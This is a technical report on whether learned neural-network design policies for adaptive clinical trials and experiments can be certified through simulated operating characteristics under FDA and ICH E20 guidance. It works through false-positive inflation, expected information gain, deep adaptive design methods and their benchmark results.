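# Certifying learned experimental-design policies by simulation before deployment

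## What a design policy is and what it would mean to certify one

In an adaptive experiment, early results change what the experimenters do next, following a plan they fixed in advance. Drug developers run such experiments to drop a failing dose or to send more patients to the treatment that seems to be working, and laboratories run them to choose the next measurement. The plan is a *design policy*, a rule that takes the record of the experiment so far and returns the next action (a dose, an allocation, a measurement, or a decision to stop). Statisticians have traditionally written these rules as formulas, but researchers have recently begun to train neural networks, called *learned policies*, to choose the next action.

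Regulators already approve some adaptive drug trials based partly on simulations. The sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial) runs the planned trial thousands of times on simulated patients and counts how often it reaches a wrong answer. Could the same kind of evidence justify using a learned policy to run a real experiment? One small trial can illustrate most of the statistical ideas needed to answer this question.

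### A trial with one interim look

Suppose 100 patients will enter a trial that compares a new treatment with an existing one, the control. Each patient either responds or doesn't. The investigators assign 25 of the first 50 patients to each arm, then look at the results. If one arm is ahead by four or more responders, they assign the remaining 50 patients two to one in its favour. For example, if 15 patients have responded on the new treatment and 10 on the control, the new treatment is five ahead, so about 33 of the remaining 50 patients get it.

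The *history* of the trial at any moment is the sequence of assignments and outcomes so far. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025), in *A computational method for type I error rate control*, define a policy for a two-arm trial as a function that takes any possible history and returns the probability that the next patient goes to the control arm. Each patient adds one of four possibilities to the history (either arm, response or no response), so 100 patients can generate 4<sup>100</sup> histories, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. The two-to-one rule uses only the number of patients who have responded on each arm, but a neural network may use much more of the history.

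When the trial ends, the investigators test the *null hypothesis* that both treatments have the same response rate. The textbook test divides the observed difference in response rates by an estimate of its random variation. If the result exceeds 1.96, they declare the new treatment better. That threshold is supposed to keep the *false-positive rate*, the probability of declaring an effect when there is none, at 2.5%. The test's *power* is the probability of declaring an effect when there is one of a given size.

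Even when two treatments are equally effective, a trial's false-positive rate can depend on the response rate they share. It can differ, for example, between a case where both treatments work 10% of the time and one where both work 90% of the time. The shared response rate is a *nuisance parameter*, a quantity that the trial isn't meant to estimate but that affects how the trial performs. The US drug regulator's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2019) therefore takes the false-positive rate, which it calls the Type I error probability, to be the maximum over all scenarios in which the null hypothesis is true. A *scenario* is one full set of assumptions about the patients and the treatments. False-positive rate, power and expected sample size are all *operating characteristics*, long-run properties that a design has under stated assumptions.

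### How adaptation breaks the textbook error rates

The 1.96 threshold is meant for trials whose group sizes don't depend on the results. In an adaptive trial they do, so a run of lucky early results can determine how much data is collected later to correct it.

*Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials* (2018) illustrates the problem with a deliberately bad assignment rule. The trial has a control and two treatments, the first of which has no effect. After a short initial phase, the rule assigns every patient to the first treatment until its average outcome, which should be near zero, rises above 0.5, and then assigns all remaining patients to the second. The first treatment's average therefore stays misleadingly high, as it would if the investigators had stopped the trial when the results looked best. In 100,000 simulated trials, a standard test with a nominal 5%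 error rate produced false positives 10.4% of the time.

Nobody would propose that rule for a real trial. A more realistic rule takes one interim look at the data and then changes the allocation. *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) tabulates the highest error rate such a rule can produce if the analysts keep the textbook test. With normally distributed outcomes and a nominal rate of 2.5%, the true rate can reach 6.2% if the investigators may change only the size of the second stage, and 10.6% if they may also change the split between the arms. To reach 10.6%, an investigator would have to know the nuisance parameter and pick the most misleading group sizes after every possible interim result. A modest two-to-one shift in allocation should produce a rate well below that.

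Policies that adapt after every patient can raise the false-positive rate by much more than a few percentage points. *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses* (Pin, Villar and Rosenberger, 2025) simulated 50-patient trials with a test at the 5% level. Under equal allocation, the false-positive rate was between 4.8% and 6.4%, depending on the response rate shared by both arms. Neyman allocation is a classical rule that sends more patients to the arm with more variable outcomes because, in theory, this gives the test the most power. When a policy using this rule started adapting after two patients per arm, the false-positive rate rose to between 62% and 82%.

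A small example shows the cause. Suppose both treatments succeed 20% of the time. The first two patients on a given arm then both fail with probability 0.64. Suppose this happens on one arm, while the other gets one success and one failure. The estimated variation on the first arm is zero, so the policy sends every remaining patient to the second. The final test compares 0 out of 2 with roughly 20% of 48. Since the first arm adds nothing to the estimated variation, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 48), or about 0.058. The difference of 0.2 is therefore about 3.5 standard errors, a clearly significant result even though the treatments are equally effective.

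A small change to the policy removes most of the problem. When Pin and colleagues made it split patients evenly whenever an arm's estimated variation was zero, the false-positive rate fell to between 4.7% and 8.6%. Enlarging the trial alone doesn't help. In their redesign of a real trial with 1,502 patients, Neyman allocation without this change had a false-positive rate of 95.9%, compared with 5% for equal allocation.

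Their results also show that a policy's false-positive rate can depend heavily on a nuisance parameter. A different policy, meant to limit treatment failures, had a false-positive rate of 80% when both treatments worked 20% of the time and 5.1% when both worked 90% of the time. Simulating it only at the 90% success rate would have missed the problem.

Adaptive trials can still be sound. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reviews theorems showing that standard tests stay valid in large samples for a wide class of policies, as long as the share of patients on each arm settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. The two-to-one rule meets that condition, as a reader can tell from its one-sentence description, but a policy that can abandon an arm after two patients does not.

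For simple designs, one can also compute the error rate exactly instead of relying on theorems. The 10<sup>60</sup> histories of the 100-patient trial reduce to 176,851 possible final tallies of patients and responders per arm, and Baas and colleagues use this kind of algorithm for trials of up to 1,000 participants. They can then set the test's threshold so that the false-positive rate stays under the limit at every response rate the arms might share. The calculation would work just as well for a neural network if its only inputs were the running tallies.

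Many designs adapt several features at once or use a predictive model to time their interim looks, which makes them so complicated that nobody can derive how the test statistic behaves. These designs have to be simulated instead. The analyst picks a scenario, draws outcomes for simulated patients, lets the policy make its decisions, applies the final test and records whether it declares an effect. After many repetitions, the fraction of trials that declared an effect estimates the false-positive rate in that scenario if the treatments are equally effective, or the power if they are not.

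### What an experiment can expect to teach

Regulators judge a trial by its error rates. Much of the work on learned policies comes from Bayesian experimental design, which aims instead to learn as much as possible from each experiment. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field.

Bayesian experimental design starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the experimenter believes about the unknown quantity before the experiment. The *likelihood* gives the probability of each outcome for each possible value of that quantity and each choice of design. After an outcome is observed, Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the updated belief. The prior and the likelihood form a *world model*, which a computer can use to simulate any number of experiments. Researchers also use these simulations as training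 data for a learned policy.

Take a water sample that either contains a contaminant or doesn't, at even odds, and a yes/no test that is right 80% of the time. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is the sum of −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* over the possibilities. At even odds it is exactly 1 bit. After one reading, whichever way it goes, the odds are 80 to 20 and the entropy is 0.72 bits. The *expected information gain* of the test is the average reduction in uncertainty, here 0.28 bits. A second reading with the same test would add only 0.18 bits on average, partly because there is a 32% chance that the two readings disagree and leave the experimenter back at even odds. A cheaper test that is right 60% of the time would bring in 0.03 bits on its first use. In general, for a design *d*, unknown *θ* and outcome *y*,

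EIG(*d*) = E[ log *p*(*y* | *θ*, *d*) − log *p*(*y* | *d*) ],

where the average runs over values of *θ* and *y* drawn from the world model.

Expected information gain depends on both the policy and the world model. Suppose the test sold as 80% accurate is really 60% accurate. The experimenter still updates to 80-to-20 odds after the first reading and still records a gain of 0.28 bits. But if we score beliefs by the logarithm of the probability they give to the truth, the experimenter ends up on average 0.12 bits worse off than with no measurement. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the model matches the real process.

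Traditionally, the experimenter updates the posterior after every outcome and then searches for the design with the highest expected gain, which can take a lot of computing in the middle of an experiment. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network beforehand to read the history and return the next design in milliseconds. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that such a network can also plan ahead, choosing a sequence of tasks for its long-run gain, whereas the step-by-step method chooses the task that looks best next.

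### The question, and what an answer would look like

A simulated trial design is a written rule, whereas a learned policy is a set of network weights. A simulator can run both the same way, because each takes in a history and returns a next step. That leaves open whether the same evidence is enough to certify both.

Sponsors of adaptive trials and laboratories that would like to automate their experiments want to know whether a learned design policy can be certified before they deploy it. So do those who propose AI that plans experiments without pursuing goals of its own. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" built around a probabilistic world model, in which a trained generator favours informative experiments and humans carry them out.

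Learned policies for clinical trials have already been tested in simulation. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a network for early cancer trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. After each group of three patients, the network lowers, keeps or raises the dose. In 5,000 simulated test trials, versions trained to avoid toxicity caused an average of 6.5 to 7.0 serious toxic reactions per trial, against 8.2 to 8.4 for four conventional designs. They identified the right dose a little less often, in 56–57% of trials against 59–60%. These are standard operating characteristics, estimated by simulation as usual. Yuan drew the test trials from the same distribution as the training trials, and used a written rule rather than the network to choose the final dose.

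In this report, a *certificate* is a statement that a named, frozen policy meets stated limits on its operating characteristics over a stated set of scenarios. For the 100-patient trial, it might state that, for any control response rate from 20% to 50%, the policy with its specified final test declares an effect at most 2.5% of the time when the treatments are equal and at least 80% of the time when the new treatment raises the response rate by 30 percentage points. The *certified region* is the set of parameter values for which the limits have been shown to hold. If the control response rate turns out to be 60%, the trial is outside that region.

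The word "frozen" excludes some existing methods. *Step-DAD* (2025) describes a policy network that keeps training during the experiment, so the network that chooses the tenth measurement may differ from the one that chose the first. A certificate could cover such a system only if it also covered the updating procedure.

Simulations are run at particular parameter values, and Robertson and colleagues warn that tuning a design by simulation gives no guarantees beyond the values explored. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, give a proven method for extending results from a grid of simulated points to the space around them. Even then, the policy's error rate must be somewhat below the limit, because simulation can establish that an error rate lies below a limit but never that it equals the limit, according to *Lifetime-valid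 decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026). That paper simulated a standard test of whether two treatments are equivalent in 252 scenarios, with 100,000 studies each. When the test was set at exactly 5%, it failed validation because the highest upper confidence bound on its error rate was 5.41%. When it was set at 4.52%, it passed, with a bound of 4.93%.

The case for treating learned policies like any other design looks strong. The proof method of Yang and colleagues works with "inference algorithms of arbitrary complexity", and a simulated false positive counts the same whether a formula or a network led to it. The case against is that reviewers also reason about scenarios between and beyond those simulated, which is harder with a learned policy. With a written rule, they can often argue that one scenario must be safer than another, and the FDA allows such arguments when a sponsor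 decides which scenarios to simulate. They can also see from Neyman's formula that it will abandon an arm if treatment fails in the arm's first two patients. They would have to run a learned policy to discover that the same history makes it abandon an arm.

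## What regulators accept as simulated evidence for an adaptive trial

Two documents describe what drug regulators want from simulated trials. The FDA's 2019 guidance gives the agency's current thinking but does not bind the agency or sponsors. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules.

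E20 was still a draft in June 2026. The only final guideline ICH's assembly adopted that month concerned good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). A news item on the November 2026 meeting, in GMP Publishing's *ICH*, reports a final guideline on stability testing and does not mention E20. Existing regional guidance stays valid until ICH finishes E20, so the 2019 document still applies in the United States.

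### Simulating a drug that does nothing

To estimate the false-positive rate, the sponsor has to simulate a drug with no effect. But "no effect" covers infinitely many scenarios, because the drug and the placebo can perform equally well at any level. The sponsor has to choose which levels to simulate and defend the choice.

The FDA illustrates this with a cancer whose patients typically survive about six months. A trial compares deaths within two years on a new drug and on placebo. If the drug does nothing, mortality is the same in both arms, but it could be 5%, 50%, 99% or 99.01%. Medical experts might be comfortable ruling out anything below 75%, given the literature and their experience of the disease. As a rough check, if half of the surviving patients die in each six-month period, 94% will have died after two years. Mortality of only 75% would mean that patients typically live for a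 year, twice as long as expected.

The sponsor then simulates the trial with mortality in both arms at 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99%, usually about 100,000 times at each value. If the estimated false-positive rate is below 2.5% at all six values, the FDA could accept that as sufficient evidence for the whole range from 75% to 99%. This is an argument from "the totality of the evidence", not a proof, because values between those six, such as 77%, haven't been simulated.

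When the real trial ends, the sponsor and the agency check the assumption against the data. The certified region covers placebo death rates from 75% to 99%. If only 50% of the placebo patients have died, the trial is outside that region, and the FDA would require more simulations.

This last step makes the approval provisional. By then the patients have already had their treatments, so if the new simulations show too many false positives, the sponsor can do little except make the final test stricter. The sponsor also has to be able to rerun the original policy, which for a learned policy means keeping the exact network weights and the software needed to run them.

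### Choosing the scenarios

Besides mortality, the FDA's list of unknowns includes the variability of a symptom score and the speed at which patients enrol. Enrolment speed matters because an adaptive policy can learn only from outcomes already observed. If patients enrol quickly but their outcomes take months to appear, most will have been assigned before the policy has learned anything.

Some trials adapt based on an early signal rather than the final outcome. For example, a cancer trial might adapt based on tumour shrinkage but test survival at the end. If the design relies on an assumed link between the two, the FDA wants the sponsor to consider what happens to the error rate if that assumption is wrong.

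Six mortality rates, three enrolment speeds and three dropout rates make 54 scenarios, or 5.4 million simulated trials at 100,000 each. Mathematical arguments can shorten the list. Suppose 20 patients receive a drug in a trial with no control group, and the investigators declare the drug effective if at least nine respond. The null hypothesis is that the true response rate is 20% or lower. The false positive rate is 1.0% if the true response rate is exactly 20%, and 0.006% if it is 10%. A lower response rate can only reduce the false positive rate, because turning a responder into a non-responder never brings the total closer to nine. One calculation at 20% therefore covers every lower rate. Statisticians call this a *monotonicity* argument.

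The argument can fail when a policy adapts. Suppose a badly built policy sometimes stops the trial after a promising run of results, before nine patients have responded. One extra responder can then turn a positive trial into a negative one, and the false-positive rate may no longer rise steadily with the response rate. Trial designers can look for this problem on paper if the stopping rule is written out, but with a learned policy they would have to rule it out for every history the network might see.

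A different shortcut helps with trials that test several outcomes. In principle the sponsor has to simulate all the outcomes for each patient, including their correlation, which may be unknown. If a trial tests two outcomes at 1.25% each, the chance of at least one false positive is 2.48% if they are independent and 1.25% if they always agree. Because independence gives the higher rate, a sponsor who expects the outcomes to rise and fall together can simulate them as independent and treat the resulting false positive rate as an upper bound. The FDA accepts this reasoning for some standard corrections for multiple testing.

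The agency is less demanding about power and expected sample size, for which it usually considers fewer scenarios and fewer repetitions enough.

### What the draft international guideline adds

ICH describes much the same procedure but asks for more. First, the sponsor should simulate the proposed design alongside a *benchmark design* whose behaviour statisticians already understand well, such as a trial with no adaptation or a group sequential trial, which can stop early at planned interim analyses. The comparison shows the advantages and disadvantages of the adaptation. It should also help to catch programming errors, because theory predicts fairly well how a simple trial behaves, and a simulator that gets the simple trial wrong shouldn't be trusted for the complicated one.

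ICH also wants operating characteristics beyond false-positive rate and power: the expected sample size and duration, the coverage of confidence intervals (how often they contain the true effect), and the bias and mean squared error of the estimated effect. Bias matters for the policies described earlier that abandon an arm after two failures. If a treatment works 20% of the time but fails the first two times, the trial ends with an estimated success rate of zero because the policy collects no further data to correct it.

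ICH suggests looking at the spread of results as well as the average, because an average can hide large differences between trials. A policy that uses 20 patients in 80% of trials and 220 in the rest has an expected sample size of 60, although no trial uses 60 patients. Expected information gain, which many learned policies are trained to maximise, is not on ICH's list. A sponsor would have to translate it into a measure on the list, such as a smaller trial with the same power.

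ICH is also stricter about the grid of scenarios. The sponsor should use all the relevant information it has, and try to quantify the uncertainty in that information and identify possible biases. It should then justify both that the grid covers every plausible scenario and that its points are close enough together. In the mortality example, the medical experts have defended the lower end of the range, but the sponsor would still need a reason to believe that nothing unusual happens between 75% and 80%.

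The ICH passage most important for a learned policy concerns designs whose false-positive rate can only be understood by simulation. ICH notes that even for the simplest trial, nobody can simulate every possible value of the nuisance parameters. Because this leaves extra uncertainty, "additional justification is expected to support such designs". The passage does not specify what would count as justification. A sponsor might offer a finer grid of simulated parameter values, a mathematical bound on the false-positive rate between grid points, or a final test that stays valid however the policy behaves.

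A design can be unacceptable despite good simulated results. ICH discourages rules that assign the next patient's treatment without any randomisation, partly because investigators may be able to predict the assignment. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the control might hold back a patient who seems likely to benefit from the new drug. A simulation in which patients arrive in random order would not show this problem. A network assigns treatment without randomisation if it always returns the same treatment for the same history, rather than probabilities used to draw the treatment at random.

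### The simulation report

The sponsor submits the evidence as a report before the trial starts. ICH lists eleven items for it:

1. the questions the simulations are meant to answer
2. the designs and methods of analysis compared
3. the operating characteristics assessed
4. the existing knowledge behind the scenarios, with references
5. the parameter values simulated, with a clinical argument that they cover the plausible range
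6. how the simulator generates data and how many times it runs each scenario, with reasons
7. the software and any custom code, with comments and instructions for running it
8. the overall results and conclusions
9. examples of single simulated trials
10. anything that limits the interpretation of the results
11. a clinical discussion of how far the results answer the original questions

The FDA's list is shorter but covers the code in more detail, because its reviewers need to verify the simulations themselves. The code should be readable and include the random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's sequence of random draws, so that a reviewer can reproduce the results exactly. The agency prefers a different seed for each scenario, because with a shared seed, one unusually favourable set of draws could make the design look better than it is in every scenario.

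A sponsor could meet most of these requests fairly easily for a learned policy. The program that loads a network and feeds it a history can be short and well commented, and a reviewer can rerun it like any other. But the reviewer can read only the simulator and the way it calls the network, because the rule that decides what happens to patients is in the network's weights.

The example trials partly make up for this. They are individual simulated trials, described from start to finish, that end in different conclusions. For the 100-patient trial described earlier, one example might have the new treatment ahead by 15 responders to 10 at the interim look, which triggers the two-to-one allocation. At the end, 38 of 58 patients have responded on the new treatment and 17 of 42 on the control. The test statistic is about 2.5, above the threshold of 1.96, so the investigators declare an effect.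 In a second example, the interim count is 12 to 11, the allocation stays equal and the investigators do not declare an effect.

Two or three such histories show almost everything the two-to-one rule does, because it can only favour one arm, favour the other or stay even. They show much less about a network whose allocations might depend on the order in which patients responded. The FDA also wants the committee that will carry out the adaptations to discuss hypothetical scenarios with the sponsor beforehand and consider whether the planned actions seem reasonable. The members can do this for a learned policy one history at a time, but they can't infer from those histories what the policy would do in others.

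Simulation evidence takes time to review. Sponsors can ask the FDA to formally assess a trial protocol in advance and respond within 45 days, but for complex adaptive designs the FDA recommends this only after extensive earlier discussion.

### When the sponsor reasons from a prior

Some adaptive trials use Bayesian methods only to guide the adaptation and end with an ordinary test. ICH expects these trials to have the same operating characteristics as any other trial. A trial that uses a policy trained on a Bayesian world model could fit this description, as long as the final test does not use the model's prior.

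The rules are less settled when the prior also affects the final conclusion. Suppose earlier studies suggest that a drug has an effect of 2 units, with a standard deviation of 1, and the new trial measures the effect with the same precision. The posterior estimate is the average of the earlier figure and the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The investigators declare an effect if the posterior probability that the drug helps is at least 97.5%, which requires an average of at least 1.39. Because the earlier figure is 2, the new trial only has to measure an effect of at least 0.77. If the drug does nothing, that still happens 22% of the time.

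This design is unacceptable by the usual standard because its false-positive rate is nearly nine times the limit. But if the prior is right, at most 2.5% of the effects it declares will be false, because worthless drugs, though they would often pass, are rare. Whether the design looks acceptable in simulation therefore depends on whether the analyst fixes the effect at zero or draws it from the prior.

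For designs that borrow information in this way, the FDA considers Bayesian properties "more informative than Type I error probability". ICH warns that a wrong prior could cause too many false positives, and notes that its members have not fully agreed on the Bayesian methods section. A developer who judges a learned policy on experiments drawn from the policy's own world model is using the Bayesian standard, which is the more forgiving of the two.

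One practical advantage of learned policies is that they can be faster to simulate. The FDA warns that Bayesian adaptive designs can take a lot of computation to simulate, because even a single simulated trial may involve heavy computation. If one interim analysis takes ten seconds, running it once in each of 600,000 simulated trials takes 69 days on a single processor. A network that runs in ten milliseconds would take 100 minutes.

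### Whether simulation can prove error control

According to an older view among statisticians, simulation can't establish error control because it tests only a few dozen of infinitely many scenarios, whereas a mathematical proof covers them all. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Collignon et al., 2018) describes European regulators as preferring analytic control of error rates.

The objection is correct, but proofs have gaps too. Many describe what happens as the number of patients becomes very large, and real trials can be small. In 50-patient simulations by Pin and colleagues, the test sometimes exceeded its nominal error rate even with no adaptation. ICH says simulation can be used to check, at the actual sample size, a method whose proof relies on large samples. Proofs and simulations also tend to share assumptions, for instance that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's,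 and both can mislead if those assumptions are false.

The disagreement is mostly about scenarios that nobody has simulated. In the mortality example, scenarios between the grid points are a mathematical problem, and the method of Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier is one way to deal with them. Scenarios outside the range are a medical problem, and a simulation study depends on experts' judgement about them. The FDA therefore checks that judgement again at the end. A proof that holds at every mortality rate would make the judgement unnecessary.

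A learned policy is at a disadvantage in this dispute because a reader usually can't tell from its weights whether it meets the conditions of the theorems that Robertson and colleagues review. Developers could build in some of those conditions, for example by making the network assign every arm at least 10% of new patients. Otherwise the sponsor has to rely on simulation and provide the additional justification that ICH asks for.

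Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies and industry groups praised the draft guideline overall but objected to having to justify the choice of an adaptive design, which seemed to them to take more effort than justifying a conventional one. ACRO, which represents companies that run trials on contract, wrote in comments published by the EMA, the European regulator, that the lack of an international framework had been a hurdle.

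The extra effort seems reasonable where the adaptation creates the risk of error, as it did in the examples with false-positive rates above 60%. ICH asks for a "clear and compelling justification" that compares the proposed design with alternatives, including non-adaptive ones. For a learned policy, the obvious alternative is a simple written rule that does nearly the same job. Yuan's dose-finding network led to fewer serious toxic reactions than four conventional designs but found the right dose slightly less often. Whether that is a compelling justification depends on how much a missed dose matters compared with one or two extra toxic reactions per trial, which more simulations can't determine.

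## How learned design policies are trained and what would be submitted

To explain a learned policy, a sponsor has to describe the simulated experiments the developers trained it on and the score they trained it to increase, whereas the sponsor can explain a written rule by printing it.

Many current methods build on deep adaptive design, which Foster and colleagues developed for experiments in general. Clinical-trial researchers have separately trained policies to choose doses.

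### Training on simulated experiments

In one of Foster and colleagues' test problems, the experimenter has to locate two hidden sources of a signal. The signal fades with the square of the distance, and each measurement gives only the combined strength at one point. The policy chooses 30 points, one after another. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw the unknown parameters, here the positions of the two sources, from the prior.
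2. Run a whole experiment with the current network. The network picks a point, the simulator draws a noisy measurement, the network picks the next point, and so on.
3. Score the experiment by how clearly its results point to the true positions.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

Scoring the whole experiment rewards planning. Suppose someone has to divide a line into three pieces, as equal as possible, with two cuts. The best single cut is in the middle, but it makes three equal pieces impossible. A policy trained on the final result can learn to make the first cut a third of the way along.

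The ideal score would be the total expected information gain. Foster and colleagues proved that the gains from all the steps add up to

EIG(*π*) = E[ log *p*(*h* | *θ*, *π*) − log *p*(*h* | *π*) ],

where *π* is the policy and *h* the complete history. Training therefore never has to compute a posterior partway through an experiment. The first term is easy to calculate, because in a simulation the true parameters *θ* are known. The second requires averaging over every possible value of the parameters, which is usually too expensive. Foster and colleagues approximate it with the true parameters *θ*<sub>0</sub> and *L* alternatives, *θ*<sub>1</sub> to *θ*<sub>*L*</sub>, drawn from the prior:

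score(*π*) = E[ log ( *p*(*h* | *θ*<sub>0</sub>, *π*) / average of *p*(*h* | *θ*<sub>ℓ</sub>, *π*) over ℓ = 0, …, *L* ) ].

The score measures how much more probable the results are under the true parameters than they are on average across a set of candidate parameters that includes the true ones. It is called a contrastive lower bound because its average never exceeds the true information gain.

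The water test described earlier shows how it works. The test is right 80% of the time, and one reading gives 0.28 bits of information on average. Suppose there is a single alternative (*L* = 1), the water is contaminated, the alternative is "clean", and the test reads positive. The ratio is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which scores 0.68 bits. A negative reading would score −1.32 bits. Half the time the alternative matches the truth, and the score is zero. The average score is 0.14 bits, half the true value, and it approaches 0.28 as the number of alternatives grows.

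The score also has a ceiling of log(*L* + 1), which is 7.6 nats for *L* = 2,000 alternatives (a nat is 1.44 bits). *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on eight tasks, with 12 hours of training each. On the location task, deep adaptive design came close to the 7.6-nat ceiling within the first hour. After that, a better policy could score barely higher than a good one. In three-hour runs, raising the number of alternatives from 256 to 4,096 increased the information gained from 12.6 to 14.6 nats. *TestBED* evaluated the finished policies with a billion alternatives, so the ceiling didn't distort the comparison.

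To adjust the weights, the computer calculates the gradient, which shows how the score would change if each weight were slightly larger. When measurements vary smoothly with the design, the computer can trace each weight's effect through all 30 steps. Yes/no outcomes don't vary smoothly, so Foster and colleagues use a different estimate of the gradient for them, which shifts the designs towards those that make high-scoring histories more likely.

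### Why the order of results can be ignored

If each outcome depends only on the parameters and its own design, not on earlier outcomes, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one likelihood for each result, so the order of the results doesn't affect the posterior. Foster and colleagues proved that, in this case, the best next design doesn't depend on the order either.

A small network converts each pair of design and outcome into a list of numbers, the program adds up the lists, and a second network turns the total into the next design. Reordering the history doesn't change the total, so it doesn't change the next design.

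This would make a learned policy for a simple trial much easier to check. With two arms and yes/no outcomes, there are only four arm-outcome pairs, so the total depends only on the number of responders and non-responders on each arm. The network therefore receives only these running counts, and a sponsor could calculate the false-positive rate exactly, using Baas and colleagues' method, instead of simulating it.

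However, a network may have trouble recovering the step number from the summed history, which matters because the value of a measurement depends partly on how many are still to come. When Kerrigan and colleagues gave the network the step number as a separate input, its information gain on the location task rose from 12.1 to 15.4 nats.

### How well the first networks did

Foster and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was the location task. For the second, they designed 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", which measure how strongly a person discounts the future. For the third, they chose four times at which to count infections to estimate how fast a disease spreads. The table gives lower bounds on the information gained, in nats, for the first two tasks and direct estimates for the third.

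| Task | Deep adaptive design | Optimised fixed design | Step-by-step adaptive method | Time to choose the designs (network / step-by-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources, 30 measurements | 10.93 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 0.05 seconds / 2.5 hours |
| Delayed rewards, 20 questions | 5.02 | 2.52 | 4.45 | 0.09 seconds / 25 seconds |
| Spread of infection, 4 observations | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.005 seconds / 32 minutes |

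On the location task, the network gains at least 2 nats over the fixed design, which means its final posterior gives the true positions at least seven times as much probability density, averaged on a log scale. The network learned to search in a spiral until it found a strong signal and then measure repeatedly nearby. Random points scored 8.30, not far below the optimised fixed design, so most of the benefit came from adapting.

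The benefit is much smaller on the infection task, where the network beats the fixed design by 0.09 nats and the step-by-step method by about the size of the statistical error. Kerrigan and colleagues likewise found that a well-tuned fixed design did surprisingly well on several popular tasks, and that no method was best on all of them. A sponsor would therefore need the comparison with a non-adaptive benchmark that ICH asks for.

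All these scores come from experiments simulated with the same world model that supplied the training data, so if the model is wrong, both the training and the scores are wrong.

### Simulators, discrete choices and retraining

Deep adaptive design needs a formula for the probability of each outcome, which many scientific simulators don't have. For example, a program can simulate an epidemic in which people randomly catch a disease and recover, even if nobody can write down the probability of a given infection count.

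*Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) replaced the formula with a second network, the critic. The critic reads a complete history and a candidate set of parameters and learns to give higher scores to the parameters that produced the history. The two networks train together, and the experimenter can later use the critic to estimate the posterior. If outcomes depend on earlier ones, as in repeated measurements of an epidemic, the method uses a network that reads the history in order.

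Doing without the formula loses little information. On a ten-step location task, the new method gained 7.75 nats, compared with 7.97 for deep adaptive design and 5.55 for the best fixed design. On the epidemic task, it gained 3.92 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best fixed design and 2.67 for equally spaced measurements. The epidemic scores are less certain because a trained critic had to estimate them, and a poor critic underestimates them. A regulator who cares about false positives could avoid this problem, because counting them requires only running the simulator.

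Both methods also assume that the design can vary continuously, like a position or a time, but a trial usually involves choosing among a few arms or doses. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022) removed this restriction in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by treating the experiment as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward at each step is how much the latest outcome adds to the contrastive score. Training no longer requires gradients through the simulator, so the designs can be discrete.

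This flexibility comes with lower information gain on problems that don't need it. On Kerrigan and colleagues' location task, where the design is continuous, the reinforcement learning version gained about 12 nats with each network they used, while deep adaptive design given the step number gained 14.3 to 15.4.

The networks described so far stay fixed during the experiment. *Step-DAD* instead pauses partway, computes the posterior from the real results, and uses it as a new prior. It then trains the network further on simulations of the remaining steps, so the network only has to handle continuations of the history that occurred rather than every possible history.

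With one hidden source and ten measurements, retraining the network after the sixth measurement raised the information gain from 7.04 to 7.76 nats. Retraining took 2,500 updates, compared with 50,000 for the original training, and even about a minute of extra computing gave a clear improvement. On the delayed-reward questions, retraining after the tenth of 20 raised the gain from 4.78 to 6.71. On a third task, in which people compared baskets of goods, retraining raised the gain from 10.2 to 13.9. A fixed design re-optimised once, halfway through that task, reached 13.0, well above the original adaptive network's 10.2, so the new data seem to have mattered more than having a learned policy.

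### Faster experiments and language models

Speed is one reason to use a fixed network. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) applied deep adaptive design to four systems described by scientific equations, including the passage of a drug through the body. The network beat both fixed designs and designs re-optimised after each measurement. Re-optimising took up to 13 milliseconds, longer than the 10 milliseconds between measurements, while the network took 0.024 milliseconds. In simulated patients who cleared the drug quickly, the policy resumed the infusion sooner. Running it on physical equipment was still future work.

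Language models can choose experiments that are hard to describe with numbers, such as questions to a patient. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on the game Twenty Questions. The world model consisted of 200 equally likely animals and a larger model, GPT-5, that estimated the probability of "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each animal and question. The reward for a question was its expected information gain under this world model.

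The trained model identified more targets than the original, both among animals and in three categories it was not trained on. A version trained on lists of diseases also did somewhat better on simulated medical interviews. When this version asked a simulated patient five questions, a separate model correctly diagnosed 90 of 95 skin cases, compared with 86 when the untrained model asked the questions. In other specialties, the separate model correctly diagnosed 83 of 92 cases, compared with 78. These differences are small for so few cases.

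Such a policy would be harder to certify than one that picks a dose. The questioning policy can ask anything that can be written in a sentence, so nobody can list its possible actions. Part of its world model is GPT-5, a commercial system whose weights the sponsor doesn't have. The sponsor could submit a record of GPT-5's answers during training, but a reviewer couldn't use that record to evaluate new questions.

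### Policies trained for clinical trials

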